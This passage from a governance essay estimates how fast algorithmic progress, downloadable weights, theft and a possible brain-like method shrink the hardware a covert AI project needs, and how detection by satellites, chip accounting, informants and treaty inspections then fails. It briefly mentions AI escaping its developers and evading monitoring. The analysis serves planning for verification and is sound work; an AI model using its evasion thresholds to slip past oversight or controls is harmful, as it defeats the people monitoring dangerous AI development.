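| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but have no strong reason to leave it out. Without it, their estimate would be four- or fivefold, not far from the 2024 estimate of threefold.

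The estimated fall in compute requirements is about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40, when it is based on the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. That rate may be a better guide to a covert project, which has little computing power and a strong reason to choose the most efficient methods it can learn about. The estimates leave out distilled models, which developers train partly on the output of a stronger model. A developer that is catching up can use distillation, so its compute needs could fall faster than sixfold a year.

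However, it may not learn the best methods at all, because companies keep many of them secret, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence that METR reviewed.

### Do small projects get the full gain?

These yearly rates assume that a new method saves the same share of computing in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from a small model one at a time. Most gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older kind of model, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even after adding improvements that other researchers had measured, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, while the 2024 estimate had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

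Most of the difference seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs get larger. The first was the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, the design behind nearly all current ones. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. The second change was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for.

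This helps a searcher, because a hidden project that shrinks its training run moves towards the scale at which new methods help least. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from using them at larger scales. If an agreement stopped that growth, efficiency might improve more slowly.

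*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show that the measured gain from better methods depends on the amount of computing at which they are compared. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead uses its 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that companies usually do the first calculation. The second better fits a covert project, which can't triple its computing every year. Over two years, the first rate gives an 11-fold gain and the second about 6-fold.

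I would not discount the usual estimates much further. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, while Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over the internet, has about 2,500 times as many. Even if efficiency improved sixfold a year for three years, a run that takes 10^26 FLOP today would still take 4.6 × 10^23, about as much as Covenant-72B took. Transformers already give a large advantage at that scale. A range of three- to sixfold a year therefore seems reasonable for planning a search, although the true rate could lie outside it.

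### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high, and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to backslashN, the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many of the models took considerably less.

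Outsiders had made the same mistake before. Willison (2025) quoted a writer in March 2025 who had heard from Anthropic after publication. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, had guessed that the main training run for one series of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he halved his estimate of the number of chips.

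Four days before Kaplan's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had associated the leading models with about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Both could be right, because Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models and leaves room for larger ones. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a researcher at Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At 40% utilization, that many H100s would finish in about five months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need only 20,000 H100s to finish in the same time, and a searcher who relied on Sacks's figure might never examine a site of that size.

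### Searches that start from a compute threshold

Many plans exempt training runs below a fixed number of FLOP. If algorithms improve, developers could train more capable models below that threshold each year, so regulators would have to keep lowering it to catch models of the same capability.

| Years from now | Same result, if algorithms improve threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
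| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the threshold fell threefold each year, after two years it would be close to the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Each reduction also covers more developers who were never the target. Sacks objects to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOP because the rules could impose costs on smaller companies and so favour the largest laboratories.

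Inspectors face the same problem if they exempt small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider exempting data centers with few AI chips, but warn that governments may have to monitor even relatively small ones, because several with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. With better algorithms, one such site could train that model alone. Today, a 10^26 FLOP training run takes about 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, 5,000 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time after 19 months. If it falls sixfold a year, they could do so after one year.

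Companies have begun to discuss limits based on measures other than compute. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pause at agreed values of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor the model's behaviour well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss.

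Anthropic would rather combine measures of how capable the finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new AI they do. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratories to check these measures. This may well be a better way to judge danger, but it is little help in finding a covert project. A searcher can estimate a site's computing power from its cooling equipment, but measuring a model's loss or testing its abilities requires access to the model.

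### How fast a dangerous site shrinks

The servers for 29,000 H100s draw about 38 MW. Each year, better algorithms reduce the number of operations the project needs and better chips reduce the electricity per operation, so the two gains multiply. Assume that chips deliver 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. This is slightly optimistic, since Epoch AI's figures for the largest data centers imply about 1.4. If algorithms improve threefold, the combined gain is 3 × 1.6, or 4.8-fold a year:

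power needed after *t* years = 38 MW ÷ 4.8^*t*

The same result needs 1.6 MW after two years. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the combined annual gain is 9.6-fold, and the result needs only 0.4 MW after two years.

The time until a project becomes too small to detect is

years until undetectable = ln(*P*₀ ÷ *P*min) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

where *P*₀ is the power the project needs today and *P*min is the smallest site the searcher can detect. For example, satellites can reliably detect a site of about 10 MW if nobody is hiding it. At a gain of 4.8-fold a year, the project falls below that after ln(3.8) ÷ ln(4.8), or 0.85 years.

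Because the formula uses logarithms, even a large improvement in detection gains little time. A searcher who learns to detect sites a tenth as large gains about 18 months if the compute a project needs falls 4.8-fold a year, and 12 months if it falls 9.6-fold. For the same reason, errors in the starting compute estimate have a limited effect. If a dangerous AI takes 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as in the example, the project becomes undetectable only two to three years later than in the example.

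Letting the run take 300 days instead of 100 would save as much power as a year of threefold progress in algorithms.

### What a freeze on new chips would change

If an agreement stopped AI chip production, a covert project would have to use existing chips, and the 1.6-fold yearly gain from better hardware would end. The project would still need fewer chips over time, because its operator could keep switching to better algorithms.

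| Yearly improvement | Years until below 10 MW | Below 1 MW | Below 0.1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms 3-fold, chips 1.6-fold | 0.9 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Algorithms 6-fold, chips 1.6-fold | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Algorithms 3-fold, no new chips | 1.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Algorithms 6-fold, no new chips | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms 1.9-fold, no new chips | 2.1 | 5.7 | 9.3 |

A freeze makes each of these times about 43% longer if algorithms improve threefold, and 26% longer if they improve sixfold. That is useful, but the agreement could gain much more time by also slowing research on algorithms.

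The last row of the table shows how. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, so restricting experiments should slow progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If an agreement cut the computing used for experiments to a tenth and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to 0.1^0.45, or about 35%, of its former speed. A sixfold yearly gain would become 1.9-fold, and the site would need almost six years to fall below 1 MW instead of two.

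Tadepalli concludes that AI itself accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, while METR had guessed 80%. Anthropic had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing as well, and Tadepalli counts its effect separately. The exponents in this model are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the main conclusion does not depend on the exact equation. If this is right, restricting research computing would slow algorithmic progress more than METR's figure suggests.

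AI could also make compute requirements fall faster. If it doubled the speed of research on algorithms, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold. With chips still improving, the site's power draw would fall below 1 MW in 11 months.

Compute requirements can't keep falling at such rates forever, because there must be some compute floor, the smallest amount of computing with which anyone could build a dangerous AI by any method. Nobody knows how low that floor is, so a searcher can't assume that requirements will stop falling before projects become too small to find.

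### More buildings to check

Smaller data centers are more common, so the searcher has more sites to check as a dangerous project shrinks. *Compute at Scale* estimates that there are 140 data centers above 100 MW, 540 above 10 MW and about 20,000 above 0.1 MW. A smooth curve through these estimates gives a rough count of the candidate sites.

| Years from now | Power needed, algorithms 3-fold | Data centers that large | Power needed, algorithms 6-fold | Data centers that large |
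|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 MW | 250 | 38 MW | 250 |
| 1 | 7.9 MW | 650 | 4.0 MW | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1.6 MW | 2,300 | 0.4 MW | 6,700 |
| 3 | 0.34 MW | 7,600 | 0.04 MW | More than 20,000 |

Both sets of figures assume that chips also keep improving. The growth matters more than the totals because the counts are dated. Once the power needed drops below 10 MW, the number of candidate sites grows three- to sixfold a year. Inspectors who could visit 1,000 sites a year would fall behind within the first year at the faster rate and during the second year at the slower rate.

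Searchers would also lose time on a larger number of innocent sites. A test that wrongly flags 1% of them would produce two or three false alarms among 250 sites and 67 among 6,700. The error rate would probably rise too, since small data centers are harder to recognise. At 0.04 MW, a project would need only a few servers, and searchers would have to consider ordinary offices, laboratories and workshops as well as data centers.

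Falling compute requirements also weaken chip accounting. Suppose 750,000 H100e remain unlocated, or 1.5% of a world stock of 50 million. A project needs about 29,000 H100e to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, so the missing chips could supply 26 such projects. If compute requirements fall threefold a year, the same chips could supply about 230 equally capable projects two years later, or 930 if requirements fall sixfold a year.

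To rule out even one such project today, a searcher would have to locate more than 99.94% of the world's chips. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, 800 chips will be enough in two years, and the searcher would have to locate more than 99.998%. A typical rounding error in a shipping record could then be larger than the whole cluster.

### What this means for Plan A

backslashN thinks Anthropic's disclosure is bad news for most agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A would let companies publish their new algorithms, on the grounds that governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models already take less than 10^26 FLOP, backslashN argues, hidden clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. In reply, another commenter suggests that covert projects are easier than the plan's authors assumed, so the pause can't last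 as long.

The forecast that a covert project would need more than a decade already allowed for a final training run lasting only days, so the size of that run can't be the whole problem. The forecast depended on the earlier research being slow. The disclosure weakens the forecast mainly if it shows that better algorithms are easier to find than the group had thought, as the second commenter suspects. But Anthropic may have needed an enormous number of experiments to find its algorithms. Even if it did, under Plan A the covert project could read about the results without repeating the experiments.

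One contributor to Plan A, giving only personal opinions in the blog post *Introducing Plan A*, warns that agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. The contributor expects this to become pressing within a few decades.

The arithmetic suggests a much earlier date if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a dangerous AI. Training it on a university cluster of 100 H100s instead of 29,000 would require a 290-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Even with no new chips, that would take about five years at threefold a year, or three years at sixfold. For the agreement to last twenty years, algorithms could improve by only about 1.3-fold a year, unless a dangerous AI takes far more than 10^26 FLOP, which it may. Plan A therefore needs a much higher compute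 requirement, a large slowdown from its restrictions on algorithms research, or both.

### If the leader becomes more efficient too

Better algorithms also help the developers who are already ahead. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of capability. The performance effect is that developers who could already reach it get a better model from the same computing power. The developers with the most computing power therefore tend to reach each new capability first.

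Suppose a leader can do a run of 10^27 FLOP and a covert project can do one of 10^25. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and both can use the improvements, in two years the same runs will achieve what would take 3.6 × 10^28 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP today. The covert project's effective compute will have grown 36-fold, but the leader will still have a hundred times as much. Whether the searcher should worry more than before depends on whether an AI is dangerous because of what it can do or because of how it compares with the leader's AI.

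If danger begins at a fixed level of capability, the leader's progress doesn't make the covert project any safer. If that level is what a developer can achieve with 10^26 FLOP today, the covert project reaches it in about 15 months. A fixed threshold fits the fear that developers will lose control of their AI. It also fits the fear that someone will use AI to design a pathogen, if designing one is much easier than defending against it.

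In reply to backslashN, Nesov says he thinks the disclosure's importance depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods discovered since then make training three times as efficient, an equally capable model would still take 10^26 FLOP. He expects Anthropic's next large model to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If these guesses are right, a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP would still cover the strongest models, but would only just cover one as capable as Fable 5.0.

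If danger depends on a project's position relative to the leader, the hundredfold advantage is reassuring. A government with much better AI could find and repair weaknesses in its software before a covert project learned to exploit them. It could also keep a military lead. The results of Gundlach and colleagues somewhat strengthen this view, because the leader gains more from new methods than a small project does if those methods work best at large scale.

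But defences take time to build, and faster progress in algorithms leaves less of it. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing reaches that capability about four years after the leader. If it falls sixfold a year, the gap is two years and seven months. The leader then has well over a year less to distribute vaccines, replace old software or do whatever else the new capability makes necessary, even though its advantage in computing is just as large.

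The leader also keeps its advantage only while it keeps advancing. If an agreement stops the open projects at a fixed ceiling, they give up the performance effect, while a covert project still benefits from the access effect. In the example, the covert project would catch up in two years and seven months if compute requirements fell sixfold a year, or in about seven years if restrictions on research held the rate to 1.9-fold.

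Someone who expects any sufficiently capable AI to escape its developers has to use the fixed level of capability, and so has to search for ever smaller sites as compute requirements fall. Most arguments for stopping every project depend on that belief. If staying ahead were enough, the leader could ignore most small projects.

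## Sudden drops in the compute a dangerous project needs

A searcher can plan for compute requirements that fall three- to sixfold a year, but the requirements could also fall a hundredfold or more at once. This happens to a single project when it obtains a finished model and no longer has to train its own. It would happen to every project if someone discovered a way to build AI with far less compute.

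### How far behind published models are

The easiest way to get a finished model is to download one. Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, so the lag behind the laboratories' unreleased models is probably longer.

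The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the test. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI (October 2026), found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on cybersecurity but only one from December 2025 overall. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can practise for public tests, so the private ones may be a better guide.

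If developers keep releasing models for download at the current pace, a comparable downloadable model will follow the first dangerous closed model by roughly three to ten months. After that, a search limited to sites large enough to train such a model would miss every smaller site running a downloaded copy.

Some harmful projects already need very little hardware. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Such attacks are far less serious than a global catastrophe, but a search for data centers would not find the people developing them.

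### What further training costs

A downloaded model may not be dangerous until someone trains it further. For a given model, the compute this takes depends on the amount of training text. Covenant-72B, for example, was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Training it on another billion would take about a thousandth as much compute, and a single server with eight H100s could finish in a day and a half.

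A billion tokens might teach a model a narrow subject, but larger improvements probably take much more compute. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index of capability where K3 had scored 44 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying of its own model that "every gain comes from post-training". Both companies made their models considerably better without training new ones from scratch. The improvements may still have taken a great deal of compute, as reinforcement learning can.

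The table shows what a project would need if the original model took 10^26 FLOP.

| Further training, as a share of the original | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Peak power of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the same as starting from scratch) | 29,000 | 38 MW |
| 10% | 2,900 | 3.8 MW |
| 1% | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 0.1% | 29 | 0.04 MW |

For a very large model, memory may matter more than speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion weights, which take up 6 terabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs 75 of them, or about 38 if the operator rounds each weight to one byte. Training all the weights typically takes about 16 bytes for each, or 600 H100s. Training methods that change only a small part of the model need far fewer.

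### Theft and imitation

A project could start level with the leader by stealing a model that its developer has never released. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the US government agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. For a searcher, preventing one theft may be worth more than finding several data centers, because a stolen model lets a project skip the stage that satellites and electricity records are best at detecting.

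Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is slower but doesn't require breaking in. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the best open-weight models owe to it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes how American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation over the summer, while Chinese developers released little that attracted attention for about two months. Some people concluded that the Chinese models had depended on copying. K3.1 Pro appeared in October despite the new defenses, and 佘 considers it an obvious counterexample. 佘 also notes that Moonshot attributes K3's progress to original changes in its design. The example isn't conclusive, since a developer could have collected the answers before the defenses improved.

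Distillation leaves evidence because the developer has to send a very large number of queries to somebody else's model, and the company that runs that model can look for accounts that do this. A project that distills an open-weight model on its own chips avoids detection this way, but its model learns from a weaker teacher.

### Copies of weights and the chips that run them

Chip accounting works because factories make a limited number of chips and each chip is in only one place. Model weights can't be tracked this way because anyone with a copy can make a thousand more, and there is no fixed total to compare with the known copies. A download counter shows how often people fetched a file from one website, but not how often they passed it on. Nuclear inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by measuring what remains, but a laboratory still has all its weights after a theft. If governments ordered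 everyone to delete a published model, they could never confirm that everyone had.

But weights do nothing until somebody runs them on chips, and more work takes more chips. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model uses 50 billion. Each token then takes about 10^11 operations, two for each weight used. An H100 working at 10% of its top speed, a plausible rate for generating text, would produce 1,000 tokens a second, enough for 20 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each.

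| AI agents working at once | H100s | Peak power of the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.65 MW |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 6.5 MW |
| 1 million | 50,000 | 65 MW |

A searcher could find the site with a million agents like any other large data center, but the one with 10,000 would fit in an ordinary company's server room. Chip accounting therefore can't show who has a stolen model, though it can limit how much work the model does in secret. That limit may not be very reassuring, because if the world stock were 50 million H100e, the 1.5% that Plan A would allow to be missing could run 15 million agents.

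### Byrnes's argument for a much cheaper method

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that superintelligence will come from a method that nobody has discovered yet and that will need very little hardware.

Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. People invented farming, science and rockets with a single brain design, which evolution had not prepared for any of them. The design must be fairly compact, because it has to fit into a genome of about 25,000 genes that also describes the rest of the body. Byrnes infers that the brain uses a fairly simple learning algorithm, mostly in its outer layer, the cortex, and acquires nearly everything else through experience. Critics reply that the brain looks messier than a language model. They add that a simple core may not help much, because turning language models into useful products took years of research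 even though their essentials would fit in a thirty-page guide.

Byrnes also believes that language models lack this algorithm and will never become superintelligent, however much compute they get. This looks less plausible than it did in 2025, now that AI does a large part of the research at some leading companies. But even if Byrnes is wrong about language models, anyone searching for rival projects would still have a problem, because the models might discover the method that needs less compute. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven, as an example of an answer that can stay hidden for a long time despite a large reward, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

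The next step is that the brain does only a modest amount of computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating it. One of them counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between brain cells:

brain FLOP per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

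Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Across all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, is enough to match the human brain.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, repeats the calculation with 10^14 synapses and 1 FLOP per signal, and gets at most 10^14 FLOP per second. A high-end gaming card from 2023 is nearly that fast. He suspects even this is too high, because a program could use the brain's methods without imitating its cells, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. He gives a 75% chance that one 2023 gaming PC could run a human-level AI at human speed, assuming researchers have had a few years to improve the algorithm.

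Training an AI also takes computing. Byrnes points out that a person takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer, so training a brain-like AI might take only about twenty times as much computing as running it for a year. For large language models, the corresponding ratio may be several hundred million. If a brain-like AI needed as much computing as twenty years of human learning, a cluster of 100 H100s at 40% utilization could train it in the times below.

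| Brain's computing speed | Twenty years of learning | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP per second | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | 2 days |
| 10^14 (Byrnes's upper limit) | 6 × 10^22 | 18 days |
| 10^15 (probably enough, according to Carlsmith) | 6 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 50 years |

Using Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, the total is only slightly more than the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Even the highest total in the table is below 10^26 FLOP. If these estimates are right, the leading laboratories have had enough hardware for some time and lack only the method.

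Byrnes expects little warning. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, developers will need at most about 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. This might take two years, or no time at all if a single training run produces both the first impressive results and superintelligence. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such an AI, and he thinks knowing where the giant data centers are would help governments only marginally. In 2025 he guessed that the method was probably 5 to 25 years away.

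### Reasons to expect a higher requirement

Byrnes lists several ways in which he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers miss an important principle of the brain and make up for it with brute force. He could also be wrong about how much memory an AI needs. He first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes, then raised this to as much as 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized 9,000 books. If an AI instead had to store something for every synapse, it might need 10 to 100 terabytes, which would fill 125 to 1,250 H100s. Jacob Cannell, who has also studied the brain's computing, thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics processors for this reason.

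A more basic objection is that researchers find new methods through large experiments. On this view, a new kind of AI would work badly at first, and its developers would need a lot of computing to learn which versions improve with scale. The transformer is evidence for both sides. In 2017, researchers at Google trained early transformers on eight graphics processors in a few days, so a small group could have discovered the design. But Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over older designs grew with scale. Developers also had to use far more computing before transformers seemed dangerous to many people.

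Several newer designs have matched the transformer without clearly beating it. Critics of Byrnes take this as a sign that most progress comes from scale. It could also mean that all these designs share a limitation that a truly different method would avoid.

The disagreement depends largely on how much compute a full-sized experiment needs. A small group can't test an idea properly if the most important abilities appear only after 10^26 FLOP, as they might in a language model, but it can if they appear after 10^23, as they might in a brain-like learner. In 2025, a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000, so many universities and start-ups could already afford one. None of them is known to have succeeded, which suggests that the method is hard to find, but not that it would be expensive to use.

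Byrnes doubts that lowering the compute needed for training would matter much for governance. He expects the weights of any human-level AI to end up on the dark web eventually, and adjusting a finished model takes far less compute than training one. A searcher who could prevent everyone else from training such an AI would still have to worry about who was running it.

### A search for 100 chips

Suppose anyone could train a dangerous AI on 100 H100s. These fit into 13 servers, cost a few million dollars and draw about 130 kilowatts, less than a typical American supermarket.

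| Search method | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Satellite images | No, because they reliably reveal only sites of about 10 MW or more |
| Electricity records | No, because countless shops and workshops use as much |
| Chip accounting | Only if it located more than 99.9998% of a stock of 50 million H100e |
| Purchase records | Rarely, because an order for 13 servers is unremarkable |
| Cloud companies' customer records | Yes, if the project rented its chips and the rules covered such small orders |
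| Readings from the chips | Perhaps, but only with access to them |
| Informants | Yes, but fewer people would know about the project |
| Locks built into chips | Yes, for new chips, if the locks held |

The world's stock would be enough for 500,000 clusters of this size. If all of them existed and a test wrongly flagged 1%, investigators would have about 5,000 innocent sites to visit. Comparing two lists of known sites wouldn't help them estimate how many projects they had missed, because such small clusters would rarely appear on either list.

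The current American rule on overseas data centers applies only to about 760 H100s or more, so a project could rent 100 without triggering it. Even readings from the chips might mislead the searcher, because a brain-like AI might learn continuously while it worked. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which was trained on examples of today's kind of AI training, might not recognize this.

Informants are the best remaining source, but a small project also needs fewer people, so fewer could expose it. At the earlier rate of 1 in 200 per person per year, a project with ten people would have about a 5% yearly chance of exposure, compared with 22% for one with fifty. Investigators could also follow the researchers who work on unusual learning methods. Byrnes expects the important discoveries to come from people who experiment with small models and publish the results. Investigators who read these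 papers might learn of the method early, but everyone else could read them too.

Only controls on hardware would stop projects that nobody had found. If factories stopped making AI chips, the existing ones would wear out over several years. If a gaming card were enough for a dangerous project, governments would have to end production of those too.

### Evidence about the compute floor

Nobody can measure the compute floor, because it covers every possible method, including ones nobody has thought of. Successful experiments can only show that it is lower than people believed. If a university trained a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro with 10^23 FLOP, the floor for that level of ability would be at most 10^23 FLOP. A hundred failed attempts with that much compute would not prove that more is needed, because the next attempt might succeed.

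Several kinds of evidence would help show whether a dangerous project could need very little compute. Neuroscientists could find out how much computing a synapse does and how much information a brain stores, which would narrow Carlsmith's range. Researchers could test whether a new method learns an unfamiliar skill from as little experience as a person needs, since this is where Byrnes expects brain-like AI to differ most from language models. They could also test whether the method keeps its advantage in larger versions. Moonshot and Z.ai could disclose how much compute their latest improvements took, which would help estimate how much a project starting from published weights needs.

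A government could commission a more direct test by giving several small teams 100 chips each and asking them to match last year's best models, either from scratch or starting from a downloaded model. If all the teams fell far short, the government would have a modest reason to keep looking for projects by searching for large sites and counting chips. If one succeeded, the government would know it needed other methods, but it would also have created a recipe that someone could steal.

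## What inspection rights or a more capable AI would add

The smallest project a searcher can find depends partly on the searcher's inspection rights and tools. A government acting alone has to search from outside, while an inspector working under an agreement can enter a building and count the chips. Someone attempting a pivotal act would have no inspection rights, but might have an AI far more capable than any human organization.

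### A government acting alone

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that national technical means can show roughly what another state is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and electricity, but don't reliably show what its computers are calculating.

IFP still wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign AI computing without the other side's help. A government that suspects there are large undeclared data centers would gain little from an agreement that covers only declared ones. A sudden advance in AI might also force governments to make a deal before the technology for checking it is ready, and the agencies would then have to certify that the other side was complying. IFP compares this to the way intelligence agencies track nuclear material in support of the IAEA. It proposes combining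 satellite and infrared images, intercepted messages, informants and chip sales records, and putting the analysts who study Chinese technology into a single organization with access to all the raw intelligence.

Such evidence may convince only the government that collected it. Baker and colleagues note that third parties have trouble checking intelligence findings, and a government that explains how it knows something may lose its source.

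Small sites are also harder to find. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100 equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect finding sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

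### The draft agreement

The same MIRI work includes the full text of a possible agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires inspectors' approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

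Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Reaching 10^24 FLOP on them would take about two years with fast 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, or about five years at the 40% utilization and lower speed assumed for the other training runs.

An appendix sets a timetable for finding existing chips and rates how useful each method would be. The ratings below are for checking on another country.

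| H100e in the cluster | Deadline for finding it | Time it needs for 10^24 FLOP | Satellite images | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Not useful | Somewhat useful |
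| 1 | Never | 32 years | Not useful | Not useful |

Except for the very largest clusters, the deadline for finding a cluster of a given size falls just before it could finish a banned run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s that started training when the agreement took effect would finish on day 12, two days after inspectors should have found it. But clusters working together could finish before their deadlines. Three clusters of 100 H100s each could finish in 39 days, ignoring the losses from splitting the work, and inspectors might not find them until day 100.

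Most AI chips are in relatively few large facilities, so the coalition could be monitoring most of the world's AI computing within days, even though most clusters would still be missing from its list. The draft requires every government to register all its clusters within 120 days, but Scher and colleagues expect the search for the smallest ones, with fewer than 100 H100e, to take two years.

Each government would search its own territory while foreign inspectors checked its work. Domestic police can use methods that foreign inspectors can't, such as posing as chip dealers. Such methods help against smugglers and private groups, but not against a project the government itself is hiding.

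### What each right adds

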